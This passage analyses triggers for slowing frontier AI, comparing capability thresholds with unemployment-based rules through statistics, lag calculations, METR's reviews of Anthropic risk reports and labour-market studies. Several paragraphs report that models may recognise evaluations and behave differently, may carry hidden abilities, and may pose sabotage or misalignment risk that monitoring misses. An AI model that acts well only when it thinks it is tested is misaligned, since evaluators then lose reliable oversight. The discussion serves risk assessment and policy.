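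Holding back a model gives workers and institutions more time to adapt, because employers can't buy it and directly replace staff with it. But unemployment figures and opinion polls would barely reflect a model that hasn't been released. If the company later released it, society could face several generations of improvement at once, after a period in which every absorption indicator had shown little disruption.

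### One written threshold in eight episodes

Of the eight episodes in the table, only the Astra delay followed from a threshold written in advance, and OpenAI applied the rule narrowly. It announced stricter controls the same day as its finding and paused only the Astra work that did not meet them. This may satisfy the framework's requirement to halt until the company has specified safeguards, but many readers would expect a halt to involve more. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

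Crossing a threshold does not always slow a developer down. When OpenAI's models approached its "High" level for biology in June 2025, the company described how it would strengthen safeguards and testing but did not report a delay.

In an August letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models and a similar 2025 commitment by Meta. He told all three companies that it was time to act on these commitments. Anthropic had already dropped its promise in February, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI had just slowed Astra, but it released the model within a month.

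The eight episodes are a small and very recent sample. Seven began between April and November 2026, and all eight involve Anthropic or OpenAI. The longest completed episode lasted nine weeks, so none of them shows whether a company could keep to a slowdown for a year while its competitors caught up. The record also depends mostly on what companies chose to disclose, so a developer that quietly delayed a model or ignored a warning would not appear in it.

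Within those limits, capability findings, a serious incident and government pressure have each slowed something. There is much less evidence about triggers based on society's ability to adapt, because the proposals that use unemployment are not in force. Even if they had been, US unemployment last summer was below both Senator Schatz's threshold and Anthropic's. The closest real case is New York's suspension of data-centre permits, which has not held back any particular model.

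## How well can dangerous capability and job loss be measured?

OpenAI held back Astra because of test results, and Anthropic's 10% rule would rely on a monthly survey of households. People can observe test scores and unemployment rates directly, but they have to infer whether a model could help cause a catastrophe or whether AI is putting people out of work.

| | Dangerous capability | Job loss from AI |
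|---|---|---|
| What people observe | How many test tasks a model completes | How many people want a job and have none |
| What they infer | How much more harm somebody could do with the model | How many of those people would have a job without AI |
| Main reason the inference can fail | Tests differ from real attacks | Unemployment has many other causes |

Testing a model on too few tasks, or surveying too few people, causes random error. Statisticians can calculate the size of this error and reduce it with a larger sample, but a larger sample does not correct a faulty inference.

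### From a test score to a danger

Suppose a rule slows development when a model can complete half of the tasks of a certain kind, and a new model completes 12 out of 20. Its score is 60%, but the 20 tasks are only a sample. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 36% to 81%. Since 50% lies inside that range, the test does not show whether the model has reached the threshold.

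More tasks would narrow the interval. If the model completed 120 out of 200, the interval would be about 53% to 67%, entirely above the 50% line. But a realistic task can take experts days to write and check, so large tests are expensive. The rule therefore has to specify what happens when the result is unclear. With 20 tasks, a developer that must slow down unless it can rule out a 50% success rate would have to act after 6 successes, while one that may continue until somebody proves the rate is above 50% would not have to act until there were 15.

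Even a precise test score does not directly measure danger. A model may answer exam questions about laboratory work, but a beginner may be unable to apply those answers in practice. The research group Active Site tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. All attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

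Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. On one task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made the novices anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

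The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology questions did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is only weak evidence that AI gave them no help, because so few people finished that even if AI had doubled the number, chance could easily have explained the difference. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an October statement by Amodei that Anthropic has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", where uplift means the extra ability a person gains from a model. The statement gives no figures, so outsiders can't compare those results with Active Site's.

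### Showing that an ability is present and ruling it out

If a model breaks into a well-defended test system without having seen the answer before, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have been unlucky or badly set up.

Tests can miss a dangerous capability by chance. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will fail 20 attempts in a row about 36% of the time. Testers who see no successes in 20 attempts can therefore rule out only success rates above roughly 17%. An attacker who can make 100 attempts with the 5% model would almost certainly succeed at least once. When a single success is enough to cause harm, the number of attempts testers made and the number an attacker could make matter more than the average score.

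Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. The result can depend on the model's instructions, software tools, any extra training and how much computing power it may use. These conditions vary widely inside OpenAI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Fortune (2026) reports that a few OpenAI staff seem comfortable directing many agents, while most use them more sparingly. A test with a small budget and an average user could greatly understate what the same model would do for an expert with a large budget.

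A buffer can allow for this, but testers cannot reliably decide how large to make it, because the right size depends on techniques nobody has tried yet. A model may also do better a year after its release, even if its developer has not changed it, because users have found better ways to direct it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. If the model behaved well because it noticed the test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this problem among its limitations. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

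METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cites weeks of public use without major incidents as one reason for confidence in Opus 4.6. Millions of real conversations can reveal problems that a test of 20 tasks would miss. But this evidence exists only after release, so it cannot be used in a trigger that determines whether to release a model.

### Tests that every new model passes

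A test can also be too easy. If one model completes 97% of the tasks and its successor 98%, both are good at them, but it is hard to tell from the scores how much better the successor is. Researchers call such a test saturated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have become saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

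Saturated tests are a serious problem for a threshold such as "AI doubles the pace of progress". While models failed the tests, the developer had good evidence that they could not do the research. Once models pass, the developer knows they can do the tasks in the test but not whether they can do the rest of a researcher's job, so it has to write harder tests or rely on other evidence.

One substitute is to survey staff. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, citing a survey of how its employees used the model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one answer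 would shift the result by five percentage points. METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by then its own tests had shown that the model could not do research in important areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. So the conclusion was probably right, but the measurement used to support it was poor. A trigger that relied on that kind of survey could give correct results for a year and then fail to detect the first model that warranted a slowdown.

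Another substitute is to record how agents do on real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results for OpenAI's research staff in October. Without human help, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

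These are real tasks, which avoids much of the gap between a test and the work it stands for. But the figures are hard to turn into a threshold, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. Suppose they gave agents only the two types of task above. Equally capable agents would succeed at about 68% of tasks overall if 80% were monitoring, but only about 36% if 20% were. As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder work, so the overall rate could stay flat while the agents' abilities grew.

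The length of each task is also an estimate, and small differences in definition matter. In September, Fortune reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That is a share of successful tasks, while later figures on unaided work are shares of all tasks attempted, so the two don't conflict. If agents finish 80 out of 100 tasks, 35 of them alone, their unaided success rate is 35%, and 45 of their 80 successes (56%) needed help.

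Even a perfect measure of these tasks would not measure the pace of AI progress. OpenAI said in September that overall progress would probably be slower than the growth in its measures of research activity. More experiments and code are only inputs to progress. OpenAI's November report describes a "jagged frontier", and a rule based on a single average would hide how much AI's ability varies between tasks.

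### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic argued in its August report that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or training. They thought the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

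That last doubt makes a finding of "low" much weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reviewer starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. Suppose the company's method finds a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 60% of the time when it is high. After a finding of "low", the reviewer should still put the chance of a high risk at about 14%. If the method missed only 10% of high risks, that chance would fall below 3%.

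The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it removed nothing. After seeing examples that the public version left out, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would therefore have underestimated the risk from poor monitoring.

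On 5 November, METR published a further review, for which it had much more access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold for automated research.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the 2018–2024 pace of improvement, was met. METR estimates that AI nearly doubled the pace, which is so close to the threshold that the estimate would settle the question only if its error were very small. The baselines may also differ, because METR's figure measures how much AI's help adds today. If progress without that help is now faster than it was in 2018–2024, a speed-up of less than twofold could still be enough to reach the threshold.

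METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that, even with more access, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but other researchers can't check how it reached them. A government that wanted to use such an assessment as a trigger would need access to the redacted material.

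### How much unemployment is due to AI?

The total unemployment rate has much less of this uncertainty. The US government surveys about 60,000 households a month, and the random error in the rate is roughly 0.2 percentage points, far too small to hide a rise from 4.3% to 10%. It is harder to find out how much of a rise AI caused, because that requires knowing what unemployment would have been without AI, which no survey can measure.

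Economists usually estimate it by comparing workers whose jobs contain many tasks that AI can do, the exposed group, with everybody else. Suppose 30% of the workforce is exposed. Over two years, unemployment rises by 1.2 points among these workers and by 0.8 points among the rest. The national rate rises by

0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.92 points.

If both groups would have had the same 0.8-point rise without AI, then AI caused the extra 0.4 points among exposed workers. Its contribution to the national rate is

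0.3 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.12 points,

or about an eighth of the rise. A government that looked only at the national rate would blame AI for up to eight times too much.

The comparison can also underestimate AI's effect, because it assumes AI did not affect the rest of the workforce. A displaced accountant may take a shop job that somebody else would have had, or stop eating out, which leaves less work for waiters. Suppose AI caused 0.3 of the 0.8 points among the less exposed workers, and without AI both groups would have had a rise of 0.5 points. AI's contribution would then be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 points, more than three times the first estimate. The observed figures are identical in both cases, so a larger survey could not distinguish them.

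Other causes of unemployment don't always affect both groups equally either. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the workers least exposed to AI, who more often have to do their jobs in person. According to SIEPR's *AI’s on the job*, Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, told a Stanford conference in 2026 that unemployment was edging up in the most exposed occupations, but much more slowly than for everyone else, because the slowdown in hiring had mostly affected manual jobs. A simple comparison would then suggest that AI had reduced unemployment, when a weak market for manual work might be hiding job losses caused by AI.

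Governments can also survey employers. Ahn and Carollo, two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, note in a paper discussed below that more firms tell the Census Bureau they use AI to supplement tasks than to automate them fully. A New York Fed survey found that firms were more likely to retrain exposed workers than to lay them off. An employer can explain its own decisions, but it may not know that it lost orders because another firm's workers lost their jobs.

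### What studies of employment have found

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, to compare employment across age groups and occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% to 16%, depending on the comparison. Most of the fall came from slower hiring rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs.

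The larger figure adjusts for shocks that affect a whole firm. If a software company cuts staff of all kinds because interest rates have risen, the comparison does not attribute those cuts to AI. It cannot fully exclude a shock that mainly affects young programmers, such as a correction after the 2021 hiring boom. The study is therefore strong evidence that something has gone wrong for these workers, but weaker evidence of how much of it AI caused.

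Even a large fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations might barely change the national unemployment rate. If these workers made up 2% of the workforce, their employment fell by 16%, and everyone affected looked for other work, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) looked for effects on unemployment itself. It measured each occupation's exposure to AI by combining lists of the tasks in about 800 occupations, estimates of which tasks a language model could speed up, and records of what people use Claude for at work. Uses that automate a task counted fully, and uses in which AI assists a person counted half. Language models could in principle speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but recorded use of Claude covered only 33%.

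The researchers then used the government's household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no measured exposure. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so they would have seen a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%.

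They also found that workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022. This fall was barely statistically significant, and they found no such fall among older workers. The results match the payroll study's on who is affected and how, although some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old jobs or taken different ones.

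In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached the same conclusion from more recent data, saying "[we] don’t see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his finding that unemployment among workers in jobs with many tasks that Claude automates had not risen relative to other workers. The national unemployment rate was 4.2% in June. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but its chief executive, Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. McCrory's data are evidence against a rise that large within the first year, but it could still happen by 2030.

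The strongest study that disagrees, Ahn and Carollo's *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), came out in the same month. It used the same household survey but defined exposure differently, combining estimates of which tasks AI could do with the share of job adverts that asked for AI skills, as a sign of which employers had adopted it. Workers with high exposure in places with high adoption still had lower unemployment than others, but their unemployment rate had risen more since language models arrived. They were finding new jobs more slowly, while job losses had changed little.

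From this, Ahn and Carollo estimated that the natural rate of unemployment had risen by about 0.2 points. The natural rate is the unemployment that remains when the economy is in neither a boom nor a slump, so their method tries to remove the effects of the business cycle. A separate theoretical calculation put AI's effect at 0.1 to 0.15 points. Ahn and Carollo warn of considerable uncertainty and report recent signs that hiring of the most affected workers was recovering.

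These findings conflict less than they seem to. A one-point difference in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of the workforce would add about 0.25 points to the national rate, so Anthropic's test could have failed to detect an effect of 0.2 points. This comparison is rough, because the studies define exposure differently and the natural rate of unemployment is not the actual rate. The evidence rules out mass unemployment caused by AI up to mid-2026, but AI could still have made it harder for several hundred thousand people to find work, since 0.2% of a US labour force of about 170 million is 340,000.

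The choice of exposure measure remains a weakness in all of this work. McEntarfer thought unemployment was rising more slowly among exposed workers, Anthropic found almost no difference, and Ahn and Carollo found that it was rising faster. A government that wanted to base a trigger on AI's share of unemployment would have to set the list of exposed occupations in advance, and the list would go out of date as AI became able to do other jobs.

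### Which indicator is better?

The total unemployment rate is better measured than dangerous capability. Its random error is small and well known, and the government asks the same questions every month, whereas developers have to replace their capability tests as models pass them. Unemployment is also a more direct measure of harm. People who cannot find work are already suffering, while a dangerous capability leads to harm only if someone uses it or the model acts on its own, and the defences then fail.

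The cause of a capability test result is easier to identify than the cause of job losses. When a model breaks into a test system, the model is clearly responsible, but a rise in unemployment may be due to a recession. An unemployment trigger can therefore slow AI because of job losses that AI did not cause. A capability trigger avoids that problem, but it can fire on a model that would never have hurt anyone.

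How much the attribution problem matters depends on the threshold. Senator Schatz's 5.5% threshold is only 1.2 points above last summer's unemployment rate, and a mild recession could produce such a rise. A rise to 10% caused by AI would probably be easier to recognise. Anthropic calculates that if everybody in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%, and unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%. Recessions usually hit less exposed workers harder. A government could therefore wait to slow adoption until unemployment reached 10% and had risen clearly more among exposed workers than among the rest.

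This extra condition would work worst if AI became able to do nearly every job. Almost all workers would then be exposed, and the gap between the groups could shrink even as AI's effect on both grew. That is close to the situation Anthropic has in mind when it proposes slowing the rollout, so its rule would need another way to distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a recession.

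## Would each trigger fire in time?

A trigger can use a good indicator and still fire too late. Detection lag is the time it takes to measure a change, decision lag is the time it then takes somebody with authority to order a slowdown, and effect lag is the time before the order makes a difference. If a company tests a model in a month and stops training the week the tests end, the total lag is little more than a month. If a government needs one month for the tests, six to pass a law and two to enforce it, the total is nine months.

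### How far a model can overshoot

Developers keep improving their models while other people measure and decide. If ability doubles at regular intervals, then

ability when the slowdown takes effect = threshold × 2^(L/d),

where L is the lag and d is the doubling time. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a human expert would need.

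This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Anthropic's June figure, given in section 1, was roughly four months. At that rate, a nine-month lag leads to an overshoot by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. A government that wanted to stop at models that can do a week of expert work would end up with models that can do almost five weeks of it.

| Lag | Overshoot if ability doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
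|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times the threshold | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 23 | 64 |

The doubling time is fairly well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because one plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or nearly five months of progress at the current rate. Testers could therefore know how fast models are improving and still be unsure by several months when one crossed the threshold.

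An overshoot of 4.8 also does not make a model 4.8 times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold. The formula is best for comparing lags. For example, cutting a nine-month lag to three months would remove one and a half doublings.

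The doubling time may be getting shorter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's November assessment that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The speed-up surprised professional forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's own contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

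### Why detection is slow

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and sometimes publishes the result much later. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, but METR did not add an early version of the model to its public list until 8 May. If time horizons double every four months, the longest could have grown by about half in those ten weeks. METR has also skipped some notable models because it has limited capacity.

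Longer tasks make this worse. METR warned in May that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. It had explained in January that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its set that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The full title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

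A threshold for the *pace* of progress takes even longer to check, because measuring a rate of improvement requires more than one model. OpenAI's threshold is five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, so it can't fire until those months have passed. Anthropic's policy avoids some of this delay by also counting a doubling the company expects but has not yet observed.

Even so, people can disagree about whether the threshold has already been crossed. Section 2 cited a report that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold. In its stock-market filing early that month, the company wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on METR's assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the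 threshold.

### Setting the threshold early

The usual remedy is a buffer, in the form of an early-warning threshold. The overshoot formula shows how low to set it:

early-warning threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(L/d).

Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 40 hours. With a nine-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the warning has to come at about 8 hours. A company that can act within a month could wait until about 34 hours. A fast decision-maker therefore needs a much smaller safety margin and will delay fewer harmless models.

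The margin depends on forecasts of both the doubling time and the government's delay. If ability doubled every three months, a warning at 8.4 hours would lead to a slowdown at 67 hours, well past the dangerous level. If the government acted in one month instead of nine, it would slow development at 10 hours, long before it needed to. The government could limit both errors by using the early warning only to start preparations, such as drafting an order and booking outside testers, and keeping a higher threshold for the slowdown itself. The preparations would shorten the delay after the higher threshold is reached, and a false alarm would waste only some paperwork.

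An early warning can also arrive late. METR judged in November that Anthropic's July models might have crossed its early-warning threshold. Almost four months had passed by then, enough time for ability to nearly double. A useful safety margin has to cover the time testers need to confirm the warning and the time governments need to act on it.

### The warning against trip wires

Some researchers doubt that decision-makers would act even if warned promptly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) caution against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams, outgrown tests meant to last for years and gained users extremely quickly, yet they write that "policy did not change dramatically in response to any single capability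 milestone".

They give three reasons. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would use indicators to structure a continuing assessment. They do recommend triggers for reassessment, for example when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. These would be triggers of the weaker kind from section 1.

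The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because nobody had promised to act when a model passed a bar exam. Astra is a better test, because OpenAI had a written rule for it. In August, four months after the RAND report came out, OpenAI tightened its controls the same day it announced its finding. The warning still partly applies, since OpenAI had to work out the details of the slowdown afterwards.

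For governments, the decision lag depends heavily on whether officials already have the power to act. The US Commerce Department used existing powers to act against Fable 5 within three days of its release, whereas New York's data-centre bill had still not reached the governor almost six months after the legislature passed it. If ability doubles every four months, it hardly changes in three days but almost triples in six months. A legislature that wants a capability trigger to work would therefore have to give a regulator the power to act before the model exists.

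### Why unemployment might never reach 10%

A trigger based on the unemployment rate could miss job losses from AI, because the rate leaves out people who lost a job and have since found another or stopped looking. AI could displace a large part of the workforce over a decade while the rate stayed below Anthropic's 10% threshold.

A simple model shows how. Suppose AI displaces 3% of the labour force each year, and displaced workers leave unemployment at a rate of 0.75 a year, so that they search for 16 months on average. After t years, AI has added

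(3 / 0.75) × (1 − e^(−0.75t)) = 4 × (1 − e^(−0.75t))

percentage points to the unemployment rate. That is 2.1 points after one year and 3.1 after two. As the number of unemployed people grows, more of them leave each month, until as many leave as arrive. The total therefore never exceeds 4 points. Starting from June's rate of 4.2%, unemployment would level off at 8.2%, and a 10% trigger would never fire. After ten years the displacements would equal 30% of the labour force, though some people would have lost a job more than once.

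This example already assumes a bad labour market. In the 2010s, about 22% of unemployed Americans found a job each month, which is an annual job-finding rate of about 3. If displaced workers found jobs at that rate, the same job losses would add only one percentage point to unemployment. With the slower searches in the example, AI would have to displace more than 4.35% of the labour force every year to push unemployment above 10%. If it displaced 6% a year, unemployment would pass 10% after about 21 months, when AI had displaced around a tenth of the labour force.

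If people keep finding good new jobs, the economy is adapting and a trigger should not fire, even under a threshold lower than 10%. But workers who find another job after displacement typically earn 10–20% less, according to research that Anthropic's economists cite in the paper discussed next. Others leave unemployment because they stop looking for work. In the example, workers would leave unemployment about 26 times for every 100 people in the labour force over ten years. If a quarter of those exits were people who stopped looking, their exits would still lower the unemployment rate.

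### Anthropic's economic scenarios

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), its own model of the US economy up to 2030. The model divides workers into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all other occupations. In the model, AI takes over some cognitive tasks, and displaced workers search for jobs, often in occupations new to them. The three scenarios start from the same data on AI use in mid-2026 and differ in how capable, widespread and disruptive AI becomes. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

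| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Does unemployment cross 10%? | No | No | Yes, probably during 2029 |

Only the extreme scenario would set off Anthropic's 10% trigger. Senator Schatz's threshold of 5.5% would not fire in the substantial scenario either, although unemployment among cognitive workers rises by more than half. The paper does not state when the extreme scenario crosses 10%, but 2029 is the most likely year, because the paper's growth curves imply that the share of tasks done with AI rises from about 17% to 30% during that year. If the government then needed six months to write rules on displacement, they might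 take effect only around the start of 2030, after more than a fifth of cognitive jobs had disappeared.

Whether an unemployment trigger fires also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. In the main version of the extreme scenario, half of the gap between cognitive workers' pay and the level that would keep them all employed closes each year. When Korinek and colleagues let pay adjust immediately, total unemployment in 2030 was 3.1%, but cognitive workers' pay was 42% lower than it would have been without AI. When pay adjusted very slowly, unemployment reached 15.2% and cognitive workers' pay was slightly higher than without AI. AI's abilities and spread were the same in each version. An unemployment trigger would miss the version in which pay adjusts immediately, so wages, which Anthropic suggests governments should also watch, would need their own threshold.

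The model is a rough guide to timing. It omits recessions and the fall in spending when people lose their jobs, which could push unemployment past 10% sooner. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside economists saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, and that more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. It also says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. If so, a capability threshold for automated research should fire well before unemployment reached 10%.

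### What happened to real labour triggers

The US has used automatic labour triggers for decades. Under the Extended Benefits programme from section 1, states can use a rule that requires average unemployment over three months to be at least 6.5% and at least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years. The second condition, the look-back rule, directs help to places where unemployment has recently risen.

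The look-back rule can also end the extra weeks of benefits while unemployment is still high. Suppose a state's rate rises from 5% to 9% and stays there. For the first two years, 9% is well above the 5% of an earlier year, so the extra weeks continue. In the third year, the rate in both previous years was 9%, so the extra weeks end even though jobs are no easier to find. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress temporarily let states look back three years to avoid this. California still lost the extra weeks in 2012, with unemployment above 10%.

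A look-back rule would suit a temporary shock from AI but not a permanent fall in the demand for labour, because it would end the slowdown just as high unemployment became normal. Without the rule, a slowdown tied to the level of unemployment might never end, as section 1 describes.

Effect lag has been a problem too. Anthropic notes that many states took months to implement emergency extensions of unemployment benefits during the pandemic because their computer systems were so old. Those states were only extending payments they already made. Rules on how fast firms may replace workers would need new definitions, employer reports and inspectors, and could easily take longer.

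In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster trigger for automatically sending people government money at the start of a recession. The Sahm rule fires when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. In past data, it signalled every US recession since 1970, usually within a few months of the start.

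The Sahm rule fired again in July 2024, when unemployment rose to 4.3%, but no recession followed. Sahm had warned that the signal might be exaggerated because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work. A false alarm does relatively little harm when the response is a payment to households, but it would do more if it forced thousands of firms to stop installing software.

We can use the displacement model to compare the Sahm rule with the two thresholds from section 3, again starting from 4.2% unemployment and assuming nothing else changes.

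| Rule | If AI displaces 3% of the labour force a year | If AI displaces 6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Fires in month 4 | Month 3 |
| Above 5.5% for two quarters (Schatz) | Month 12 | Month 9 |
| 10% (Anthropic) | Never | Month 21 |

The Sahm rule is much faster because it responds to a change in unemployment instead of its level. For the same reason, a slow enough rise never triggers it. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, unemployment rises by about 0.8 points in three and a half years. If that rise were steady, it would be less than a quarter of a point a year, and the Sahm rule would not trigger at any point in that period.

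### Earlier signals

Firms usually stop hiring before they lay people off, so hiring data should give an earlier warning than the unemployment rate. The payroll study in section 6 may be an example, since the national rate had barely moved when the study came out.

That study's finding would be hard to turn into a trigger. Its estimates ranged from 6% to 16%, so a trigger set at 10% would have fired under some versions of the calculation but not others. If the recovery in hiring that Ahn and Carollo noticed continues, an AI slowdown that began in 2025 might also look like a response to a false alarm.

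Job postings are available even sooner, since websites can count them daily, but they have been less reliable. On the jobs site Indeed, postings for software developers reached more than twice their pre-pandemic level in early 2022 and then fell steeply. The fall began before ChatGPT came out that November. A rule that slowed AI when postings dropped by a third would have been triggered by the end of a hiring boom rather than by language models.

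Early signals can also overstate the final job loss. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that AI's job losses show up before the jobs it creates. If so, a trigger that counts only losses would sometimes fire over losses that later hiring would offset. The paper's estimates are too imprecise to show how often. Its baseline estimate of the loss is only about 1.4 times the standard error, and the sign reverses when all industries are weighted equally. Even if new jobs come later, they may go to different people in different places.

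These signals are probably best used to shorten the decision lag. A sharp fall in hiring could require a government to collect better data from employers and draft the rules on displacement. The rules would take effect only if there were clearer evidence in unemployment or pay.

### Which harms can people repair?

A late trigger does less damage if people can undo the harm. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded or a spy has stolen, or a pathogen that has begun to spread. Lifland and colleagues think that if US companies soon train an AI that outperforms all human AI researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. In these cases, a slowdown that comes a month late may do little good.

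Lost income is easier to repair. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI, and everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. This depends on AI making the economy much richer. In a variant where AI replaces many workers but raises output much less, compensation would use up 84% of the gains. Korinek and colleagues add that no new technology has ever led to transfers on this scale.

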